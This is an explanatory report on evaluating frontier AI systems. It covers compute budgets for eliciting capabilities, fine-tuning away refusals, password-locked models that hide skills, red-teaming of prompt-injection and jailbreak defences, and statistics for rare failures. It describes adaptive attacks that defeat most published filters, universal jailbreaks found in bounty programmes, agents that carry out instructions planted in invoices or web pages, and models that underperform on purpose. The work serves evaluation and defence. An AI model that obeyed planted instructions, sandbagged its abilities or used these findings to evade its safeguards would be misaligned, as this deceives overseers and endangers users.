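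OpenAI and AISI both recommend reporting a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising with budget. For example, a developer would write "at least 22 steps with 100 million tokens" instead of "the model can complete 22 steps".

Drawing out a system's best performance can take a lot of compute. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model succeeds 20% of the time with 2.5 million tokens and gains five points per doubling, it would succeed about 42% of the time with 50 million tokens, which is 4.3 doublings. Gaining another five points would take an additional 50 million tokens per attempt.

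A fixed token cap lowers measured performance most on long tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for risk. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. AISI also estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

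*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking, using six OpenAI and Anthropic models on software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The study allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual limits. It ran every task five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and five times without. Larger budgets substantially improved results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on command-line tasks. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a low cap can also hide progress between generations. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

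More computing does not always produce much stronger performance. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose job was to improve other models. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents plateaued because they used the extra tokens to refine their strategy when they needed a different one.

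A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than a rising one, but it isn't proof. McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of long conversations can produce a false plateau. A tester who sees a plateau should change something other than the budget before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

### Repeated attempts and the cost of a success

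A tester can also spend the budget on several fresh attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, which AISI defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k separate attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts.

Testers need results for each task, not just the average, to predict whether repeated attempts will raise a model's score. A model that averages 5% might have a 5% chance on every task, in which case 12 attempts at each would raise its score to 46%. Or it might solve one task in 20 every time and never solve the others, in which case its score would stay at 5%.

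Fresh attempts become more attractive as runs get longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but at the largest budgets each would have gained more by spending the extra tokens on independent attempts than on a longer run.

A low success rate may still be enough for an adversary who can afford to fail. AISI credits Irregular with proposing cost per success as a measure: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose the assistant manages the theft in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $200. The expected cost per success is

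$200 ÷ 0.05 = $4,000.

That is cheap for a thief who hopes to steal £50,000. He has an even chance of succeeding within about 14 attempts, at a cost of $2,800, but needs 59 attempts, at a cost of $11,800, for a 95% chance.

The figure depends on how much the thief spends on each attempt. In this invented example, every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
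|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| $200 | 5% | $4,000 |
| $800 | 10% | $8,000 |

AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their difficult challenges. Very small budgets produce almost no successes, and very large ones prolong runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from. A thief who can retry without limit would choose to spend $200 an attempt. But if the bank freezes the account after five failures, his overall chance of success is 23% at $200 an attempt and 41% at $800, so he might well spend more. The company should report the whole table, not just the cheapest row.

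With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's individual runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The total grows because a good estimate needs many tasks, each repeated many times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it avoided between 57% and 97% of planned runs. It requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the purpose of the test may be to find a rare success.

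### Removing refusals and training for the dangerous task

A refusal in a capability test looks like a failure, so companies often test a version of the model that rarely refuses. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this because even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with a jailbreak or basic fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

OpenAI went further in 2025 with gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and the developer cannot recall it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. It assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and millions of dollars of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

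The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model had scored 0 because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

OpenAI researchers then trained one version of gpt-oss for biology, using a web browser and a mixture of specialist datasets. One dataset contained laboratory protocols in which o3, another OpenAI model, had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. The researchers trained a second version on 264 hacking challenges, reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

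The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally a little stronger than the rival open-weight models. The hacking version's gain on the professional challenges was small enough to have been chance, and no model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little risk, and released it.

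Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated those models, which makes the comparison with rivals conservative in that respect. The absolute results are less certain because the harnesses were simple and the training data limited. Many failures on the hacking tasks came from poor time management or giving up too early, which a better harness might have reduced. However, AISI reports that extra budget rarely changed results until about November 2025, so a larger budget alone might not have helped a model from summer 2025.

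Outside reviewers changed some of this work before publication. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR was especially concerned about ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols, because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. OpenAI corrected an early version that overstated performance and reran all the models. It also added the planted-error training data, described its assumed attacker more precisely, separated refusals from real failures, and, for one evaluation, plotted performance against the number of attempts.

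OpenAI turned down a proposal to run all its tests with a stronger harness that samples several options and keeps the best. It wrote in its model card that it expected limited gains from full reruns. OpenAI also did not publish the scores that would have counted as "High", although METR asked twice for clear criteria. Readers can therefore judge how hard OpenAI tried, but they can't tell how close the model came to the "High" threshold.

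### Hiding a skill to test the testers

When every method fails to find a skill, the skill may be absent or the methods may be poor. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations by hiding skills they knew the models had. They trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

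Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a hidden skill in full. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the answers, also worked in many cases. The methods were less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a concern when a model surpasses its testers, because they may be unable to provide them. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) later hid skills in ways that made them harder to recover, and only fine-tuning worked on a coding task.

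These locks are artificial, and a model that underperforms deliberately might be harder or easier to unlock, but the exercise is still a useful check on the testers. The assistant's makers could lock its payment skills in a spare copy and see whether their testers can find them. If the testers can't, their failure to find a theft skill in the real product is very weak evidence that it lacks one.

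### How much effort is realistic

Testers can also overstate how likely or severe a problem is by using an excessive budget, as OpenAI warns in its guidance. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. A well-funded group searching public code for weaknesses on its own machines could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

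Feedback during a test can also be unrealistic. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack worked, so testers can fairly give a model the same feedback in a hacking test. A novice with a laboratory protocol may not learn for weeks whether it was right, so a test that marks each answer immediately provides help the novice would not have in practice.

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to match their effort to what the relevant adversary would realistically invest, given his alternatives. This requires a judgement about the adversary, which the company should record next to the score. For the assistant, the entry might be: "5% success at $200 an attempt, with refusals removed, compaction on and unlimited retries; the success rate was still rising at $800 an attempt." A reader who thinks the thief has less money, or that the bank is more alert, can then adjust the conclusion.

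The judgement will also go out of date as computing gets cheaper and better harnesses spread. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for later techniques or giving results an expiry date. If the price of computing halves every year, the $4,000 theft will cost $1,000 after two years, even with the same model and harness. A company that dismissed the risk because its likely thief had only $1,000 should repeat the test well before then.

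## Red teaming the safeguards

Suppose the developers of the office assistant have shown that it can empty an account if nothing stops it. Customers' money then depends on the safeguards: the assistant's refusal training, a filter on incoming invoices, the £500 payment limit and an alert to a staff member. A red team tests these safeguards by trying to get money out of the dummy account.

The attack may be a jailbreak by the user or a prompt injection, in which somebody else plants instructions in material the system will read, such as an invoice or a web page. The assistant's makers worry mostly about injections, since an attacker would usually be trying to steal from the user. A developer worried about chemical weapons has to think more about jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker.

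### Planning the attack

The company first describes the adversary's skill, time, money and access. For example, the adversary might be a dishonest supplier with £5,000 and two weeks of a competent programmer's time. He can send the target firm as many invoices as he likes. He can also subscribe to the assistant and practise on his own account, where his failures will not alert the firm.

The company should usually assume that an attacker knows how the safeguards work, because descriptions leak and attackers can learn a lot from which attempts get through. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) urge AI companies to give human red teamers the details of every defence in the system, in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

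Next, the company decides what counts as a breach. An unapproved payment does, but it also helps to record how far each failed attack got. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records separately whether an agent reaches the attacker's web page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful action. In 15% of runs with no defence in place, one type of agent reached the attacker's page and then did nothing there. If a defence had been on, a tester might have wrongly credited it with stopping the attack.

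Breaches are harder to define when the danger is harmful information, because answers can be more or less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on the universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. They reason that an amateur weapon-maker would need reliable help with many steps. To succeed in their main test, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer every question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

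Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", was disappointed by this choice because an attack that works on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. He has a point, since a trained chemist may need help with only one step. Anthropic's later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), also counts attacks that answer more than five of eight questions.

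An attack can also damage the model's reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a type that had beaten Anthropic's older filters. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and the other cut it to 32%. An answer obtained that way may well be wrong, but the difference between the two scores suggests that a patient attacker could find an attack that does less damage.

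During the attack, the red team revises its methods freely and logs all queries, hours worked and computing costs. When it finds a breach, the company repairs the safeguard and tests it again with both new attacks and the old ones. The last round has to use the exact configuration that customers will get. In a trial by Sharma and colleagues, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. They fairly did not blame the filter, but the answer would have been just as useful to a criminal.

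### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to replay a published list of attacks. Suppose the assistant's filter stops 495 out of 500. The company could report that only 1% of attacks succeed, but the supplier can try all 500, keep one of the five that work and use it on every customer. If the company trains the filter on those five, the filter may stop all 500, but the supplier will write a new attack.

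Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero after testing them against fixed lists of attacks or automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
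| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% on each |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | At least 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 95% on MELON |

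MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a public benchmark, but an adaptive search reached 96% on tasks from the same benchmark. An automated attacker given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one given details of how it worked, so keeping the defence secret helped a little. Successful searches typically needed only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model.

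Testing with a fixed list of attacks can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the benchmark's standard attack every time, but adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of cases. A developer who added a useless filter to the model and tested it only with the standard attack would therefore have reported a perfect score.

Some of the defences helped. PIGuard cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, although the agent's success on its ordinary tasks also fell, from 74% to 39%. The twelve defences do not include systems in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so the study may have missed the strongest type of defence.

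### People and programs as attackers

Nasr and colleagues also compared human attackers with an automated search. They ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and both the participants and the search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. In each of these, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans, because many people attacked each scenario and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

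Human testers are good at noticing possibilities that nobody built into the test. A tester might wonder, for example, whether the assistant checks a supplier less carefully after three honest invoices. But human testers are expensive, vary in skill and tend to give up on hard targets, so a safeguard may pass only because nobody spent much time attacking it.

An automated attack program can spend the same effort on every version of a safeguard, which makes it useful for comparing results before and after a repair. However, it finds only what its scoring rewards, and it may learn to earn high scores in a way that reveals nothing about the defence. This happened in one test, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

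A company that can afford it should use both outside red teams and a fixed list of attacks. Outside teams may have skills that the company's own staff lack. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested GPT-5.5 as an outside team. The fixed list is still worth rerunning after each repair to check that old vulnerabilities have not returned.

### New attacks and revised attacks on web agents

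In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a test of defences for agents that operate websites. The attacker controlled part of a page, knew how the defence worked and could try up to ten versions of the page. On average across the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both agents that see only screenshots and browser agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

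That average makes adaptation look more important than it was. With no defence at all, the agents already fell for the unrevised pages about 90% of the time, and most of the defences barely improved on this. Four defences are more informative, because they had stopped every attack in an older published set. These are the attackers' success rates on browser agents:

| Defence | Older published attacks | New attacks, unrevised | New attacks, revised |
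|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | Not tested |
| WARD, smaller version | 0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD, larger version | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

The two WARD detectors failed on unfamiliar attacks even when the attacker made no revisions. SnapGuard did much better on the new pages and failed only when the attacker could revise them. The agent in these tests was a small open model, and a stronger one might do better. But pages that worked against the small model also worked against two other models more than 80% of the time under every defence.

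Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the larger WARD detector by retraining it on their attack pages. The success rate of the unrevised attacks fell to zero, but the detector now raised false alarms on between 39% and 77% of harmless pop-ups, up from about 1% or less. Many customers would switch off a filter with that many false alarms. Testing whether the repair lasts would also require a new round of adaptive attacks.

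### A safeguard outside the model

An attacker can keep rewording a malicious text until a filter fails to recognise it. Rewording cannot defeat the assistant's £500 limit, because the check uses only the amount and does not process the invoice text.

In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent, a more elaborate safeguard of this type, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent sits outside the model and checks each action against a list of what the agent may do. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. With Progent, a standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%.

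This is evidence, though weak, that not every defence fails once the attacker adapts. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that the changes they made to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better. In the banking tests, that was the adaptive attack, which succeeded 3.7% of the time. In tests with the messaging program Slack, it was the standard attack, which succeeded 10.8% of the time. The third set of tests produced no successful attacks even without a defence. Choosing the better attack each time gives an average success rate of 4.8% across the three sets.

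Narisetty and colleagues wrote one adaptive attack by hand and tried it on one small model. They work for a company that builds its products on this type of defence, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. Progent also reduced the agent's success on its ordinary tasks under attack from 45% to about 26%.

A rule outside the model still seems a sensible protection, because it limits an attacker to actions it allows. For the assistant's customers, the limit caps each theft at £500, but a supplier could send many invoices for £499.

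### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to break its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One filter checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

Sharma and colleagues had already invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the work, 183 of them took an active part. They spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, but nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated attacks. The classifiers cut the attacks'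 success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The public challenge ran for a week and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. For the first five days, nobody got the system to answer all eight questions. On the last two days, four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

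The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak, whereas the invited testers had found none, but the two results are not directly comparable. The invited testers attacked a stricter prototype and had to get it to answer more questions, on a wider range of weapons. In the public challenge, an automated grader gave participants immediate feedback that a real weapon-maker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have repaired them or investigated suspicious users. A real attacker, however, would have more than a week.

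### Effort as a unit of measurement

If the assistant's makers call their safeguards "robust", a customer cannot compare that with the supplier's two weeks of programming. "No breach in 40 expert hours" is a finding that he can use. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a breach in every hour of work, and would need T hours on average. The chance of finding nothing in 40 hours is

e^(−40/T).

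The probability of going forty hours without a breach is 5% if T is 13 hours, 23% if T is 27 and 67% if T is 100. Forty hours without a breach are therefore good evidence that T is more than 13, but not enough to tell whether it is 27 or 100.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how long attackers took to find universal jailbreaks. Attackers had found four in an older version of the classifiers, after 27 hours on average by their own account. They found only one in a newer design, after 100 hours. Counting less complete breaches too, the older version had 13 in 695,000 queries and the newer one had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The difference could easily be luck, because if the newer design had been no better, 226,000 queries would have produced about four breaches on average, and two or fewer about one time in five.

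The results also depend on who attacks. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in a version of the new design that uses less compute, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. More than 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no universal jailbreak in the final version, though another group with better tools might find one in far fewer hours.

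Forty people working for one hour each are unlikely to find an attack that takes a full day of trial and error, so a useful report gives the number of people and the longest individual effort as well as the total hours. It should also include the uncertainty in the total. For the invited test of the prototype, Sharma and colleagues gave a best estimate of 4,720 hours and a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

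For automated attacks, the number of attempts matters more than the hours spent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% after a hundred, so some targets were probably much harder than others. A company that published only the 4.7% figure would badly mislead a customer whose supplier could hide an attack in each of a hundred invoices.

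The assistant's developer might report that three experts, who knew how the filter worked and had their own copy of the product, spent 120 hours and $2,000 of computing on the attack. They got one unapproved payment through after 71 hours. The developer repaired the filter, and the same experts then spent 60 hours on the new version without a breach. The first 120 hours don't count as testing of the new version, because the experts spent them on the old filter.

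### When to stop

A company does better to set the amount of testing in advance, based on its description of the adversary, than to stop when testers no longer find successful attacks. If Anthropic had closed its challenge after five days, it would have reported that hundreds of people had failed to get past all eight questions. The supplier can buy two weeks of work, or about 80 hours, so 60 hours of testing on the repaired filter is too little. Even 80 hours would leave no margin for a supplier who is luckier or more inventive than the experts, or for the many other suppliers who might try.

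The company can stop testing early if the results are bad enough. If the experts get money out within an hour after each of three repairs, the company will learn little from another week of attacks and should redesign the safeguard or lower the payment limit. If the experts find no breach, the company can use the pattern of failed attacks to forecast how often rarer attacks would succeed.

Attackers keep trying to break a model's safeguards after its release ends a round of testing. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company closed one invitation-only bug bounty programme in May 2025 and moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and public forums.

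### The charge that red teaming is for show

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed how the industry uses red teaming and found little agreement on what it involves. They accept that it can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that most current work focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and treats red teaming as only a small part of what safety requires.

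*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, replies from experience. It calls some scepticism healthy and argues for imitating real attacks on whole products, not just testing a model against a benchmark. Microsoft has an interest in defending its own practice, but this approach addresses the complaint about narrowness.

The charge is fair when a company says only that it has red-teamed a product, because readers cannot tell whether the testing lasted an afternoon or a year. It is much less convincing against Anthropic's challenge, because the company set the terms publicly, paid people to beat the challenge and published the result when they did. Feffer and Sinha offer questions to guide future red teaming, and a company could publish its answers along with its results.

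Even an honest and expensive test can cover too little. If the assistant's developers let the experts attack only the model and its filter, nobody will test whether someone could get the £500 limit raised by phoning the help desk and pretending to be the customer.

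## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

The developers of the office assistant run it on 1,000 invoices, and it never makes an unapproved payment. If they sell it to 10,000 firms that each give it 30 invoices a day, it will handle 300,000 invoices a day. The company needs to know how high the failure rate could still be after a test with no failures.

### What zero failures prove

Let p be the chance of an unapproved payment on one invoice. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean test would be. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

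(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%. That allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses, or 900 a day among its customers. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the company cannot establish that from this test.

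Bringing the limit down to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. At ten cents a trial, that would cost $300,000, and a person or program would have to check all 3 million results. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in a million. Long tasks are even harder to test, because a whole run counts as one trial. To show that the assistant fails in fewer than one in 1,000 three-day runs, the company needs 3,000 clean runs, which would take 300 copies a month to complete.

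The rule holds only if the trials are independent. If the 1,000 trials were 20 attempts at each of 50 invoices, the company has tested only 50 invoices, so the limit for a fault that depends on the invoice is about 6%.

The estimate also depends on a reliable grader. If the grader detects only 80% of failures, the limit rises slightly, from 0.3% to about 0.375%. False alarms cause more trouble. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless results, 3 million trials produce about three real failures and 300 false ones, and a person has to tell them apart.

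Finally, the rule applies only to invoices from the same distribution as the test. The company could accurately report, "We saw no failures in 1,000 independent trials, so we have 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3% for invoices like those of our pilot customers."

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which an OpenAI model showed no sign of one type of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one run in 900. The paper also cites a figure of 0.0% from the GPT-6 Astra system card. A percentage like that is hard to interpret without the number of samples.

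When a test finds no failures before or after a repair, developers also cannot tell whether the repair worked. Reichherzer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to avoid a particular security mistake in code. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the retrained model would typically both show no failures. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to establish that the training had made the mistake rarer.

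Benchmarks on which models score close to 100% have the same weakness. A model that is 99.9% reliable would get a perfect score on 1,000 questions 37% of the time, even though it fails a hundred times as often as one that is 99.999% reliable. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring such small failure rates precisely by ordinary sampling is prohibitively expensive.

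### Rare answers to a fixed question

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query safely many times and then dangerously. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A test that asks each query once cannot distinguish an elicitation probability of zero from one of 1 in 1,000.

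In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. For each request, they first recorded the answer each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

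| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge graded the answers, and even a very good judge makes mistakes over 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put 63% of the requests in the right-hand column. The Olmo result suggests that the judge did better. Even if every Olmo answer it flagged was harmless, its error rate there was only about 2 in 100,000. The same rate would explain about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of that increase is probably real.

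### Forecasting from the highest scores

Elicitation probabilities can help predict failures that have not happened yet. If the worst of 100 invoices has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the assistant misbehave, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance, the worst of 100,000 is probably more likely still to do so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a forecasting method based on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

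The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set. One way is to sample many answers to each query and count the failures. Another way, which takes much less compute, is to pick one specific bad answer and use the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to give it.

The tester then converts each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p, from −1.93 at p = 0.001 to −1.53 at p = 0.01 and 0.37 at p = 0.5, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The conversion makes the highest values easier to extrapolate.

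Next, the tester ranks the scores and estimates the survival function S(ψ), the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores.

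Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so log(1/n) = aQ + b. Since log(1/n) = −log n,

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The tester can now choose an n far larger than the test set, calculate Q, and convert it back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

The invoice example uses two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic simple. The line through them has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58.

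| Number of invoices | Q | −log p | p for the worst invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.53 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 2.05 | 0.13 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of invoices shrinks −log p by a third. The worst of 100,000 invoices would have about a 13% chance of causing an unapproved payment, and a supplier who sent it ten times would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one such payment.

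Developers can also use the line to forecast how many queries will exceed some danger level, and the probability of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. That probability can be high even when the risk from each query is low, because small risks add up across many queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method with model-written questions meant to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used four Claude models, with 100 to 1,000 questions in the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 in the simulated deployment. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the test questions instead of the ten worst.

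The straight-line method's forecasts of the worst question's elicitation probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit. More importantly for safety, the straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit in 72%.

The straight-line method needs a reasonably large test set. With 100 questions and a deployment of 10,000, it was slightly less accurate than the log-normal fit. With 1,000 questions, its average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude for every deployment size. Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

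Across all the settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error factor of 50 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses may have been harmless, because confusing one chance in a billion with one in a trillion is an error of a factor of 1,000. The average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

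Most of these tests measured the chance of one fixed sentence, but a model can reveal the same information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and checking them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast whether any question would succeed more than half the time and were right in 75% of cases.

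The largest deployment in any of these experiments had 500,000 queries, while a popular model handles billions. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale.

### A test on real prompts

The method gave a less encouraging result when Schwarzer and Niekum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested it on real users' messages. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), they took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

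Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the errors to three causes. One is that the highest score in a test set depends partly on luck, and the usual way of plotting it tends to make the line too steep and the forecast too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

The tail may also not follow a straight line. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line among rarer queries, and too high if they rise more slowly. The tester cannot easily check this by estimating the tail's shape from the test scores, because such estimates are unreliable, as *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns.

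The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that the test set does not contain. Suppose one invoice in 5,000 includes a hidden instruction. A test set of 1,000 invoices has an 82% chance of containing no such invoices, but the assistant's customers would send about 60 of them a day. If the test set contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary invoices, and no line drawn through those scores would show what a hidden instruction does.

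This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Jones and colleagues generated all the questions about a given substance from one set of instructions to one model, so the questions are likely to resemble each other, whereas real messages are much more varied.

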